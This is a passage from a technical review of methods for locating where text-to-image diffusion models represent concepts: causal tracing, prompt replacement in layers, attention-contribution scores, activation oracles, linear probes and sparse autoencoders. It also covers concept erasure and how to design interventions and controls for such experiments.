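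DeepFloyd was again the exception, because its controlling layers depended on the prompt. They started at layer 6 for "the British Monarch" and at layer 12 for "the President of the United States", so a ranking from one prompt may not apply to another in the same category. OpenJourney, a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on images from another generator, had the same controlling layers as Stable Diffusion 1.5. Basu and colleagues infer that the locations depend more on the architecture than on the training data. But fine-tuning starts from existing weights, so OpenJourney may have inherited the locations from Stable Diffusion.

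Causal tracing found most cross-attention layers unimportant, while LocoGen found two that control style. The two methods test different things, so their results can disagree even in a model with just two relevant layers.

| How the two layers work | Restore one layer in a corrupted run | Withhold the concept from one layer in a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| The concept needs both | Concept stays away | Concept disappears |
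| Either one is enough | Concept returns | Concept stays |

The style may need several layers at once, which would explain why restoring one layer doesn't bring it back but withholding it from two removes it. A researcher who wants to remove a concept needs the withholding test. Causal tracing is more informative about whether a layer could produce the concept on its own.

### Measuring what each block takes from the text

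LocoGen has to generate new images for every set of layers. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* instead uses a score that a researcher can compute during ordinary generation. For one text token $j$ and one image token $i$, the attention contribution in a block is

$$\text{cont}_{i,j}=\left\lVert\sum_{h=1}^{H}\text{attn}^{h}_{i,j}\,\mathbf{v}^{h}_{j}\,W^{h}_{o}\right\rVert_2$$

Here $\text{attn}^h_{i,j}$ is the attention weight in head $h$, $\mathbf{v}^h_j$ is the token's value vector, and $W^h_o$ is the matrix that converts the head's output into an update of the image token. The score is the length of the total update that the word contributes to that image patch. A high attention weight doesn't guarantee a high score, because the value vector may be short or the heads' updates may cancel out.

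The full procedure has four steps.

1. Write prompts that contain the concept, such as "the Batman walking through a desert", and generate images from several seeds.
2. In each block, average the contribution of the concept's tokens over all image tokens, and then over prompts and seeds.
3. Select the $K$ blocks with the highest averages.
4. Generate images from a separate set of prompts, but give the selected blocks a neutral version such as "a character walking through a desert".

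The team ran this on three diffusion transformers. PixArt-α and SANA have separate cross-attention, so the last step only requires a different text input. In FLUX, which has joint attention, the team ran the neutral prompt alongside the original and copied the neutral prompt's text vectors into the selected blocks. The score also applies to joint attention because the part of the attention map in which image tokens attend to text tokens serves the same function as cross-attention, as *What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026) describes.

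For the test, the team built a dataset called LocK with six categories: 1,108 artistic styles, 50 kinds of unsafe content, 40 animals, 31 copyrighted characters, 30 celebrities and 20 famous places. They scored the images with CLIP and a vision-language model, and for the artistic styles they used a network that compares styles.

In PixArt-α, which has 28 blocks, replacing the prompt in the top four blocks removed the styles of about 80% of the artists. Removing Picasso's style typically required six to eight blocks, and removing Van Gogh's required about twelve, more than 40% of the model. In FLUX, the VLM's scores fell much more for copyrighted characters, places and celebrities than for animals, so animals seem to depend on more of the network.

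The team also grouped the artists by how many blocks each one needed and used GPT-4o to look for a pattern in the lists. According to its output, abstract, simple styles needed fewer blocks than detailed ones. The idea is plausible, but the evidence is weak because GPT-4o was working from lists of famous names and nobody rated the complexity of the styles independently.

The team compared the shortcut's accuracy with that of a search through every run of six neighbouring blocks in PixArt-α. The best run lowered the style score by 0.081, from 0.848 to 0.767. The six blocks with the highest attention contribution lowered it by 0.070, or 86% as much, and finding them was about 28 times faster. Ranking blocks by attention contribution therefore gives a good set but not the best one, even though it allows any six blocks and the search covered only neighbouring ones.

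One reason may be that attention contribution, like the size-based scores for single weights, measures activity. It measures how much a word adds to the image tokens, but not whether later blocks use the addition. It also has no baseline, so a block that takes in a lot from any noun will score high for "Van Gogh". Subtracting the score for a neutral phrase would correct for this. Testing randomly chosen blocks would show how much the top four differ from any other four.

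*Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* extends the method to generators that build a picture from coarse to fine scales. Ranking whole layers worked poorly there, so the team scored each combination of layer, scale and position in the image. Giving neutral text to the top-scoring 5% of these combinations in the model Infinity-8B reduced nudity detections from 211 to 55 on 4,703 prompts. But the images' FID, a measure of how much they differ from real photographs, rose from 29.3 to 52.4.

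### Individual attention heads

A score for a whole layer can hide a few specialised heads. *SACE* (2026) gives an example from another coarse-to-fine model, which has 40 layers of 28 heads each. Attention to the word "nude" averaged only 0.045 across all 1,120 heads but reached about 0.8 in some.

Some attention heads have narrow functions. *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) examines how a model places two objects according to a phrase in the prompt. A single cross-attention head passed most of the information from the relation words to the first object's region, and a few heads did the same for the second object. These heads were active at the first denoising step, when the image was pure noise. The researchers think the head matches relation words to positions in the image grid, so it doesn't need a visible object.

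*Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts* (Park, Ko and colleagues, 2024) scored all 128 cross-attention heads of Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 34 broad concepts, such as "Material", "Animals" and "Geometric Patterns". GPT-4o supplied ten example words for each concept. The team then generated 2,100 images from unrelated prompts and tested every head at each of the 50 denoising steps.

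1. Pick one word at random for each concept, for instance "white" for colour, and compute its key vector in that head.
2. Compute the attention from the current image to all 34 words, as if they were the prompt.
3. Average over image positions and give one point to the concept with the highest value.

Each head assigns 105,000 points in this way. A concept's points across all the heads, rescaled to add up to 128, form its head relevance vector. The method needs no paired prompts, and one pass covers every concept on the list. But at every step each head's point must go to a concept on the list, so a head that does something else still gets assigned to the closest concept.

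To test the vectors, Park and colleagues weakened the heads one after another, once from the most relevant to the least and once in reverse. For an image of a copper object, the copper look disappeared after they weakened the 11 most relevant heads for "Material". In the reverse order, it remained until they had weakened 71 heads. CLIP scores over 30 to 150 images per concept showed the same difference, and a comparison with random orders also supported the ranking.

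The "weakening" multiplies a head's attention to the prompt's words by −2. Multiplying by zero would remove the head's contribution, while −2 reverses it and doubles its size. The copper may therefore disappear partly because these heads now push the image away from copper. This makes the heads useful for controlling the concept, but it doesn't show that removing them would make the copper disappear.

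The vectors can also correct misinterpretations of ambiguous words. Stable Diffusion often draws an apple when a prompt clearly means an Apple device. Park and colleagues reduced such errors from 63.0% to 15.9% by strengthening the heads for the intended concept and weakening those for the unintended one.

### Attribution patching through an activation oracle

Attention scores describe a head only up to the point where it writes its output. Attribution patching also estimates how the rest of the network uses that output, but it needs a scalar output metric to differentiate. If that metric is computed from the finished image, the gradient has to pass back through all the remaining denoising steps and can become unstable.

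Yamamoto and colleagues avoid this by taking the number from the middle of the generation. They trained a Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle, a language model that answers questions about the finished image from the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium partway through. A small convolutional network compresses a block's 1,024 image tokens into 64 vectors. These replace 64 placeholder tokens that precede a question, such as "What color is the door?", in the input to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the training data, about 2.5 million questions and answers on 500,000 images. They trained separate oracles for steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28, and each took about nine days on one A100 GPU.

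At step 6, the image is still mostly blur. The oracle correctly answered 66.6% of questions about details the prompt left open, according to Gemini 3.8 Flash, while a VLM shown the image decoded at that step answered 43.5% correctly. The oracle still got 35.9% right without any activations, so a good part of its score comes from guessing likely answers.

#### From answers to scores

For each pair of prompts, such as the red door and the blue door, the team generated both images from the same noise. The oracle gives an answer for each run, $\hat a_a$ ("red") and $\hat a_b$ ("blue"). The metric compares how likely it finds the two answers, given the activations $H$:

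$$M=\ell(\hat a_a\mid H)-\ell(\hat a_b\mid H)$$

where $\ell$ is the logarithm of the answer's probability, averaged over its tokens. Suppose that the answers are single tokens and that, in the red run, the oracle assigns a probability of 0.8 to "red" and 0.1 to "blue". Then $M=\ln 8\approx 2.1$. With the probabilities reversed in the blue run, $M$ is about −2.1.

Each component $c$ adds an output $w_c$ to the image tokens. Its score is the change in that output between the two runs, multiplied by the average slope of $M$:

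$$\text{score}_c=\big\langle w_c(u_a)-w_c(u_b),\;\bar g_c\big\rangle,\qquad \bar g_c=\sum_{i=1}^{32}\beta_i\left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial w_c}\right|_{u(\alpha_i)}$$

Here $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the denoiser's inputs (the noisy latent and the text) at step 6 of the two runs. The slope is averaged over 32 mixtures of these inputs, $u(\alpha)=u_b+\alpha(u_a-u_b)$, with weights $\beta_i$, a method called integrated gradients. Like scoring model weights at reduced strength, it can detect interchangeable parts that would otherwise score zero. The team placed more of the 32 values of $\alpha$ where $M$ changes fastest.

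The team scored 1,375 components: attention heads, the constant terms of the attention layers, and feed-forward layers. The oracle reads the activations after block 20, so the last three of the model's 24 blocks have no scores. For each of the five attributes (render style, saturation, main subject, wetness and door colour), the team averaged the scores over 16 prompt pairs.

#### The swap experiment

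For the test, they chose 16 new pairs per attribute with a clearly visible difference. They swapped the outputs of the top $k$ components at all 28 steps, and GPT-5.6 Luna classified each image as showing one of the two values. Images that were no longer coherent counted as failures.

| Components swapped | Random choice | Ranking through a VLM | Ranking through the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.5% | 32.5% | 56.2% |
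| 8 | 8.7% | 38.8% | 65.0% |
| 16 | 8.7% | 58.8% | 81.2% |
| 32 | 12.5% | 60.0% | 86.3% |

Each figure is based on 80 images. The randomly chosen components were the same type as the oracle's, with a feed-forward layer matched to a feed-forward layer, so the gap doesn't come from swapping larger components.

The VLM ranking used the same procedure, but with gradients from a VLM that answered the question from the blurry image at step 6. With 32 components, it did as well as the oracle's ranking on some attributes, such as door colour, where both reached 87.5%. For render style, the oracle's ranking reached 87.5% and the VLM's reached 12.5%, which was below the random choice. An ordinary VLM may therefore be enough for an attribute that is already recognisable in the blurry image.

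A component can score high for an attribute without being specific to it. Feed-forward layers in the first blocks, especially block 0, ranked near the top for every attribute, and swapping them could change almost anything about a picture. Yamamoto and colleagues therefore ran a second test. They trained a small add-on to eight components to push images towards a target value. With the top eight for the target attribute, it succeeded in 34.4% of images, averaged over four attributes. With the top eight for main subject it succeeded in 16.9%, and with eight random components in 8.1%. So the top-ranked components are partly specific to their attribute, but components chosen for a different attribute still did about half as well.

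The share of the scores that came from text tokens fell at later generation steps, which agrees with the earlier findings that the prompt matters most near the start. All these results come from one model and one training run per oracle.

### Choices that the prompt leaves open

The methods described so far all measure the effect of words in the prompt. But the prompt "a photo of a person" produces a man or a woman, young or old, and has no word for these attributes that could be corrupted or replaced. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (Zaleska, Popek and colleagues, 2026) studies which parts of the model determine them.

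They generated images from such prompts, used a classifier to label each one (for example as a man or a woman), and recorded the activations of every attention layer. For each layer and step, they averaged the activations over the image and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the label from the averages. They ranked the layers by probe accuracy.

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, probes after self-attention layers were clearly more accurate than probes after cross-attention layers, and the best probes were around the middle of the network. Zaleska and colleagues suggest that the choice starts as chance variation in the noise, and that self-attention makes the parts of the picture match. Hints of long hair in one place and lipstick in another would then develop into one consistent face.

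A probe can only show where a choice is readable. To test whether the layers affect the choice, the team added the probe's direction to the activations, pushing each batch of images towards a randomly chosen option. They measured bias as the distance between the actual and desired shares of each group. For gender, the unmodified model scored 0.564, equivalent to about a 90:10 split on a single prompt. Steering after cross-attention reduced this to 0.365 (about 76:24), and steering after self-attention in the same blocks reduced it to 0.085 (about 56:44). Steering after self-attention also worked better for age and race.

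Fine-tuning gave less consistent results. Retraining the self-attention layers reduced gender bias more than retraining the cross-attention layers did, but it reduced age and race bias less. The steering result may partly reflect how well the probe's direction fits each kind of layer, and not only which layers determine the attribute.

The choice of layers did matter in SDXL. The team steered 100 images of "the USA president" towards Barack Obama. Steering the top 20 of the 70 self-attention layers succeeded in 83% of images, compared with 51% for a random 20. Steering all 70 succeeded in 91%, but changed the rest of the picture much more.

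Zaleska and colleagues also argue that unstated choices use a different mechanism from stated ones. They trained probes to tell whether a picture of a man came from "a photo of a man" or "a photo of a person". On new images, the probes were right 62% of the time for men, 71% for women and 89% for younger people, compared with 50% for guessing. The activations therefore differ, but the word "man" appears in only one of the prompts, and it could leave a trace in the activations even if the same mechanism produces the man in both cases.

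### Choosing a method

The methods differ in what they cost and what they can be used on.

| Method | Smallest component tested | Main cost | Prompts needed | Generators tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | One layer | One image per layer and caption | Captions with the concept | U-Nets; clearest in early Stable Diffusion |
| Prompt replacement (LocoGen) | A few adjacent cross-attention layers | One image per set of layers and prompt | Pairs with and without the concept | U-Nets |
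| Attention contribution | One block; one position in coarse-to-fine models | Ordinary generation | Concept prompts to rank, neutral versions to test | Transformers with separate or joint attention; coarse-to-fine models |
| Head relevance vectors | One cross-attention head | 2,100 images for all concepts together | No pairs, but a list of words | U-Nets with cross-attention |
| Activation oracle | One head, split by text and image input | About nine GPU days per oracle | Pairs that differ in one attribute | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
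| Linear probes | One attention layer | About 3,000 images and a classifier | Prompts that leave the choice open | U-Nets and transformers |

For a concept that the prompt names, attention contribution is a sensible method to try first on a current transformer, because it needs no training and the neutral prompts test the result directly. However, it doesn't score feed-forward layers, which were among the most important components in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The oracle can find these layers, and training it is easier to justify for someone who plans to study many attributes of one model, because the same oracle works for all of them.

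## Finding responsible features with sparse autoencoders

Weights, neurons, heads and layers are parts of a network's design, and none has to correspond to a single concept. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. If a neuron is active for both churches and dogs, silencing it to remove churches will also affect dogs. The usual explanation, called the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, meaning a pattern of activity across many neurons. This works as long as only a few concepts are present at once.

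A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network meant to recover these directions. Researchers train it on activations recorded from the generator, and each direction it learns is a feature they can add or remove.

### How the rewriting works

Let $x$ be the activations at one position in the image. A common type of SAE computes

$$z=\text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b))\big),\qquad \hat x=b+\sum_i z_i f_i$$

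The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives every feature a score. ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest. The decoder multiplies each remaining score $z_i$ by that feature's vector $f_i$, then adds the results and a constant $b$ to get $\hat x$. Training minimises $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$ without using labels, so the SAE learns to rebuild the activations $x$ from a few features at a time.

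Suppose a layer has only two neurons but represents three concepts, with the vectors $(1, 0)$ for church, $(0, 1)$ for snow and $(-0.6, -0.8)$ for dog. The first neuron's activation rises with churches and falls with dogs. For simplicity, let $b$ be zero and let the encoder score each feature by taking the dot product of its vector with $x$.

| Picture | Activations $x$ | Scores: church, snow, dog | Rebuilt $\hat x$ |
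|---|---|---|---|
| Church (strength 3) with snow (1) | (3, 1) | 3, 1, −2.6 | (3, 1) |
| Church (3) with dog (2) | (1.8, −1.6) | 1.8, −1.6, 0.2 | (1.68, −0.16) |

The SAE rebuilds the snowy church exactly, and subtracting $3f_{\text{church}}$ leaves only the snow. In the second picture, the church and dog vectors partly cancel, so the SAE underestimates the church and almost misses the dog. Real SAEs have far more dimensions, but they make this kind of error too.

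There are two ways to change a feature during generation. One is to add its vector directly to the activations, with a positive $\beta$ to strengthen the feature or a negative one to weaken it:

$$x' = x+\beta f_i$$

The other option is to edit $z_i$ and pass the decoder's output to the rest of the generator. Doing so also discards everything the SAE did not reconstruct.

### Features at different denoising steps

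In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained SAEs on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They chose three cross-attention blocks, one at the U-Net's bottleneck and one on either side of it, and recorded what each block added to the activations at the first, middle and last of 50 steps. Each combination of block and step had its own SAE, which represented 1,280 activations with 10 or 20 active features out of 5,120.

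The researchers generated images from 40,000 prompts to label the features, and used a detector and a segmentation network to outline the objects. They gave a feature an object's name if its active region overlapped the object's outline with an IoU above 0.5. They then used these labels to predict where objects would appear in the finished image. At the first step, features from the bottleneck block predicted the layout with an average IoU of about 0.26, although the model's own estimate of the image was still unrecognisable.

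The team then intervened on the bottleneck block. To move an object into one quadrant of the picture, they added its feature vectors there and subtracted them elsewhere. To change the style, they added one feature everywhere.

| Stage of the intervention | Object in the chosen quadrant (chance: 25%) | Style edits counted as successful | Average gain in CLIP similarity | Visual change in style edits (LPIPS) |
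|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

The layout result is good evidence that the early features have a causal effect. The success rates for style are harder to interpret, because any rise in CLIP similarity to the feature's labels counted as a success. The final stage scored 78% on this measure even though Tinaz and colleagues saw only minor changes in texture. The average gain in similarity is more informative, and it was about three times as large in the middle stage as in the others.

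The comparison between stages has two weaknesses. For layout, the team set the intervention strength to 4,000 in the early stage and 400 in the middle stage, so the interventions differed in strength as well as timing. For style, the team used a separate SAE at each step, so the "cartoon" feature from the middle step had no exact counterpart at the other two. The team used the feature with the most similar labels instead, and a poor match could explain some of the early failures.

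*Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) avoids this matching by training one SAE on six points of the generation together. At each point after the first, Yeung and colleagues subtract from the activations whatever a linear model can predict from the previous point, which ties most features to the step where something changes. To test this, they switched the prompt partway through generation, such as from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known steps. The five features that changed most identified the right step in 60% of 1,160 cases, compared with 25% for guessing and for an SAE trained on the raw activations. The test only shows when features change, and the paper leaves the features' causal role open.

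### Features in a large transformer

In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) applied SAEs to FLUX.1 Schnell, a transformer with 12 billion parameters. They mostly studied block 18, about halfway through the model, and trained the SAEs on images generated in a single step. Most of the variation in FLUX's activations lies along a few dozen directions, and in a standard SAE over 99% of the features were "dead", meaning they almost never activated. Rescaling the activations before training reduced this to under 30%.

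Adding features to part of the picture often had the expected effect, but only if the prompt was already related to the feature. An anime feature changed the image for "A cartoon" and had no effect on "A person". The team steered only the first five of seven steps, because steering all seven caused visible flaws. Subtracting features was less effective and removed only small details. These observations come from examples, without success rates, but they matter for ablations because subtracting a feature may not remove something that adding it can produce.

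### Erasing a concept through its features

*Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, October 2026) uses SAE features to decide how to retrain a model. Its main experiments are on SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL that needs only one to four steps. It reuses SAEs from *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024), which trained them on four cross-attention blocks and found that the blocks specialise, with one mainly affecting composition, one details and one style.

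Xiahou and colleagues score feature $i$ by its share of a block's total activity on prompts with the concept, minus its share on prompts without it:

$$\text{score}_i=\frac{\mu_i^{\text{with}}}{\sum_j\mu_j^{\text{with}}}-\frac{\mu_i^{\text{without}}}{\sum_j\mu_j^{\text{without}}}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the feature's average activation. A feature that makes up 4% of the activity on church prompts and 1% on other prompts scores 0.03. The method then has three steps.

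1. Choose the block that contains the highest-scoring feature, and keep every feature in it that scores at least 20% as high.
2. Run the concept prompts, multiply the top feature's activation by a negative number (−9 for churches) and the others by proportionally smaller ones, and decode the result.
3. Retrain the block to produce these decoded outputs for the concept prompts, and its original outputs for other prompts.

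The SAE is no longer needed after that. The table gives the share of one-step SDXL-Turbo images in which a classifier did not find the concept. SAEUron is an earlier method that edits SAE features while the model runs.

| Concept | Unmodified model | ConceptPrune | SAEUron | Concept Acupuncturist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 7.4% | 38.3% | 13.8% | 94.2% |
| Van Gogh style | 57.7% | 75.6% | 76.9% | 95.9% |
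| Church | 1.6% | 26.4% | 50.0% | 84.4% |
| Parachute | 1.6% | 14.8% | 34.0% | 45.6% |

The Van Gogh figure is less impressive than it looks, because the classifier already missed the style in more than half of the unmodified model's images. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, SAEUron's average removal rate over the four concepts was slightly higher than Concept Acupuncturist's (97.4% against 95.4%). However, its FID was 267, compared with 82 for Concept Acupuncturist (lower is better), so much of SAEUron's success there probably came from ruining the images.

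The team also suppressed features one at a time. Suppressing a single feature was enough to remove nudity, but suppressing any one of the five most active church features left churches in the images. An SAE therefore doesn't guarantee one feature per concept, and features, like weights, may need to be removed as a group.

The method reverses features, as Park and colleagues did with attention heads, and retrains the block, as CeFlune does, so its erasure results are limited evidence about what the unmodified model uses. Xiahou and colleagues also report two scores that compare SAE features before and after erasure, and their method does much better than the others on both. But they acknowledge that such scores may favour methods based on SAEs, and their method's training targets came from the same kind of features.

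### Naming a feature

An SAE's features are numbered but not named, so researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at the images that activate it most and describing what they share. Shabalin and colleagues automated this with a VLM, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which wrote a description and then judged whether other images fitted it. By this measure, SAE features were easier to interpret than most neurons.

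A label based on the images that activate a feature most strongly can be too broad, because these images don't reveal where the feature stays inactive. If the top images show dogs and cats, "animal" fits all of them, even if the feature never responds to a bear. The label can also be too narrow if the top images all show dogs but the feature also responds to cats.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) treats a neuron's label as a prediction of when the neuron is active. Recall is the share of activating images that fit the label, and precision is the share of images fitting the label that activate the neuron. The paper gives an example with six images, which show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active for the dogs and the cat, so the correct label is "pet".

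| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Asking people whether the images that most activate a feature fit a label measures only recall, the share of those images that the label covers. If the feature responds to pets, the label "animal" will score as well as "pet". Precision, the share of images fitting the label that activate the feature, would show that "animal" is too broad, but on precision alone "dog" would score as well as "pet".

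Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two sanity checks for any metric that scores labels. The missing labels test deletes a random half of the correct label's positive cases, which makes the label too narrow. The extra labels test adds random positive cases until there are twice as many, which makes the label too broad. A sound metric should give a lower score in both tests. They tried 18 metrics and required each one's score to drop by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of the neurons.

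| Result | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Pass both tests | Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve), F1, IoU |
| Fail the missing labels test | Precision, difference in mean activation |
| Fail the extra labels test | Recall, AUC (area under the ROC curve), balanced accuracy, correlation on a sample made up half of top-activating inputs |
| Fail both tests | Accuracy, Spearman rank correlation |

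Most of the failures happen when a concept is rare. If a feature is active on 5 of 10,000 images, and a label covers those 5 and 5 wrong ones, the label's accuracy is 99.95% but its IoU is only 0.5. SAE features are rarely active by design, so this problem affects them more than it affects most neurons. In a separate test on neurons with a known function, correlation was the best of the metrics at ranking correct labels above incorrect ones.

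These experiments used image-recognition and language models, not image generators. The arithmetic behind the failures applies to any model, but the ranking of the metrics that passed might not. Using a generator's prompts to identify which images contain a concept also misses many positive cases, because a prompt such as "a village in winter" can produce a church without mentioning one. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that evaluations with such gaps favour feature labels that are too narrow.

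Good scores on a metric can hide differences that matter for an intervention. Shabalin and colleagues compared their SAE with another dictionary method and found similar interpretability scores for both. But when they inspected the features, the SAE's were more often objects, such as hats and faces, while the other method's were more often colours and textures.

### What a label leaves untested

A label describes when a feature is active, but adding the feature may have a different effect. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether features chosen by what activates them also produce the matching edit, using 1,000 requests such as making a table wooden. For each request, they chose one feature by comparing the text with the 64 image patches where each feature was most active, then added its vector within the outline of the object. With a request like "red dress", matching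 the whole phrase can select a feature for dresses in general. Subtracting "dress" from the request before matching raised the average gain from 0.022 to 0.031 on SANA-Sprint, one of the three models tested. The best set of features on that model achieved 86% of the gain from a direction computed from the target image's activations. These gains are probably optimistic, because the same image-text model selected the features and scored the results, and the researchers kept the best strength for each case.

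Any large enough vector will change the image, so an effect on the image isn't sufficient evidence that a feature is responsible for a concept. Comparing the effect with that of a random vector of the same length, added at the same positions and steps, shows how much of it is due to the feature. A claim that training found the model's own features also requires comparing the SAE with an untrained or partly random one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on language models by keeping parts of the SAE at or near their random starting values and training the rest. The partly random SAEs scored about the same as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

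Results on images are more encouraging. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) counted features of an image-recognition model that respond to nearly every class in a category, such as whales (a single class also counted as a category). They found 479 among the SAE features and 6 among the same number of random vectors. The random vectors had no trained parts, so they were a weaker baseline than Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs.

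Finally, a test has to account for the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The SAEs that Tinaz and colleagues trained on activations from the prompted pass explained between 37% and 65% of the variance, so they added feature vectors directly to the activations instead of passing on the decoder's output. Concept Acupuncturist, however, uses the decoder's output as its training target, so some of its effect on churches could come from reconstruction error. Repeating the procedure with a multiplier of 1, which leaves every feature unchanged, would measure the effect of that error.

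A high explained variance doesn't guarantee useful features. Xu and colleagues trained one SAE that explained 99.97% of the variance while using only 1.5% of its features. Korznikov and colleagues tested four SAE designs on artificial data with known features. The SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but three of the designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. A low explained variance limits what we can conclude from a failed ablation. If the model still generates churches after we remove every church feature, the information may lie in the part of the activations that the SAE didn't capture.

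## Designing the intervention and its controls

A ranking of weights, heads or features is a prediction of how the images will change when someone alters the top-ranked ones. Researchers can alter a component in several ways, and the choice affects the result. The choice of comparison also affects the result, because almost any large change to a generator will remove a concept, such as a church, from some of its images.

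### Five ways to intervene

Suppose a neuron's activation is 5.4 when the model draws a church, 4.9 when it draws an empty street, and 5.0 on average over many prompts. We can use these invented numbers to illustrate what four interventions do to the church run.

| Intervention | New activation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 0 | −5.4 |
| Set to the average | 5.0 | −0.4 |
| Swap in the value from the street run | 4.9 | −0.5 |
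| Double | 10.8 | +5.4 |

**Setting a component's output to zero** tests whether the model can still draw the concept without it. But only about 0.5 of the change in the table is related to churches. The rest comes from removing a nearly constant signal that later layers received throughout training. Without that signal, those layers may produce smears, in which case the church disappears along with everything else.

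Setting a component's activation to its average keeps the constant signal and removes only the variation between prompts. It is safer to compute a separate average for each denoising step over a broad set of prompts, because an average over church prompts leaves the church signal in place, and an average over all steps may be wrong for every one of them. Even then, the result can be unnatural. If a neuron is at +3 for red doors and −3 for blue ones, its average is 0, which might never occur for a real door. Setting a thousand neurons to their averages at once can also produce a combination that no single picture would.

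**Swapping** tests whether a component carries the difference between two particular prompts. The new values all come from one real generation, so they are consistent with each other, but they may not match the image they are put into. If the door is on the left in one run and on the right in the other, the swapped signals arrive in the wrong place. Yamamoto and colleagues reduced this problem by starting both runs from the same noise, but still found that swapping many random components could break the image. Swapping also misses components whose output is similar in both runs. For example, a swap between a church and a castle won't reveal a component that draws stone walls.

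**Scaling** multiplies a component's output or weight by a factor, which lets a researcher see how the images respond to different strengths. Factors between 0 and 1 usually stay close to normal operation, but factors well above 1, or below 0, can produce activations that never occurred in training. As the experiments on CAD's negative components showed, a factor of 1.5 may do nothing while a factor of 3 damages most other concepts.

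**Replacing the prompt in chosen layers** tests what information those layers use from the text. Each layer still receives an ordinary prompt, so this method probably disrupts the model least of the five. But the model never trained with conflicting prompts, such as "Van Gogh" in some layers and "a painting" in the others. The method also can't isolate what a layer contributes once the concept is in the picture. If the early steps have already drawn the outline of a church, later layers may complete it without the word.

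With any of these, the researcher must also decide whether to intervene in one or both of the predictions that guidance combines. A shift of $\delta$ in the prompted prediction alone becomes $s\delta$ after guidance, where $s$ is the guidance scale. The same shift in both predictions stays at $\delta$, because it cancels in the difference that guidance scales. At a scale of 7.5, the same intervention could therefore be 7.5 times as strong in one experiment as in another. Yamamoto and colleagues swapped components in both predictions.

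### Choosing components to compare with

The basic control is to repeat the intervention on randomly chosen components. If zeroing 1,000 top-ranked weights removes 70% of the churches and zeroing 1,000 random ones removes 60%, the ranking accounts for little of the effect.

This baseline varies a lot between concepts. In the swap experiment, 16 random components changed the render style in 31% of images (5 of 16) but never changed the colour of a door. An average over all attributes would hide this difference. A single random set can also give an unusually high or low result, so it is better to draw many sets and report the range.

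The random components should match the selected ones in kind and position in the network, as well as in number. Yamamoto and colleagues matched the kind of component and avoided the oracle's top 64, but they didn't match position. A random feed-forward layer from a later block may affect much less of a picture than one from the first blocks. When the components are single weights, the random ones should also be similar in size to the selected ones. CAD multiplies each weight by its gradient, so its top-ranked weights are probably larger than average, and removing the same number of random weights from the same layer would remove less of the network.

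Showing whether the selected components are specific to the concept requires comparing them with components that matter for something else, rather than with random ones. Yamamoto and colleagues made this comparison in a test that steered eight components at a time. They ran it only in directions where fewer than 20% of the unsteered images already had the target value. This precaution is sensible because steering toward "wet", for example, can't raise the share of wet images much if most are already wet.

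### Seeds and prompts

Using the same seeds before and after the intervention removes differences caused by the starting noise and lets the researcher follow individual images. Suppose the number of images containing a church falls from 80 to 60 out of 100. Matching the images by seed could show that 20 lost a church and none gained one, or that 35 lost one and 15 gained one. In the second case, the intervention may be changing the images in general more than it is suppressing churches.

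Keeping only the seeds that originally gave a clear church makes the starting rate 100%, so even an intervention that reshuffles the images at random will seem to remove the concept. Repeating the intervention on the random components with the same seeds shows how much of the drop in that rate comes from this selection.

The prompts for ranking components should also be separate from the prompts for testing them. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* used 20 prompts per artist to rank the blocks and another 30 to test them. Researchers should also avoid using the test prompts to tune anything else, including the strength of the intervention and the number of components.

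### Comparing at equal image change

A strong intervention can score higher than a weak one just by changing more of the picture. If someone steers a photograph so hard that it becomes a pencil drawing of something else, a judge checking for a pencil sketch will still accept it.

Yamamoto and colleagues dealt with this in a separate steering experiment. For each of eight attributes, such as watercolour, rain or golden-hour light, they trained small add-ons for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that pushed images towards the attribute. They did this in three ways: with the activation oracle, a VLM that looked at the blurry image at step 6, and Concept Sliders, an existing method that learns from a pair of phrases. The strength settings of these methods aren't comparable, partly because the oracle's add-ons acted only on the prompted prediction, whereas the sliders acted on both the prompted and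 unprompted predictions.

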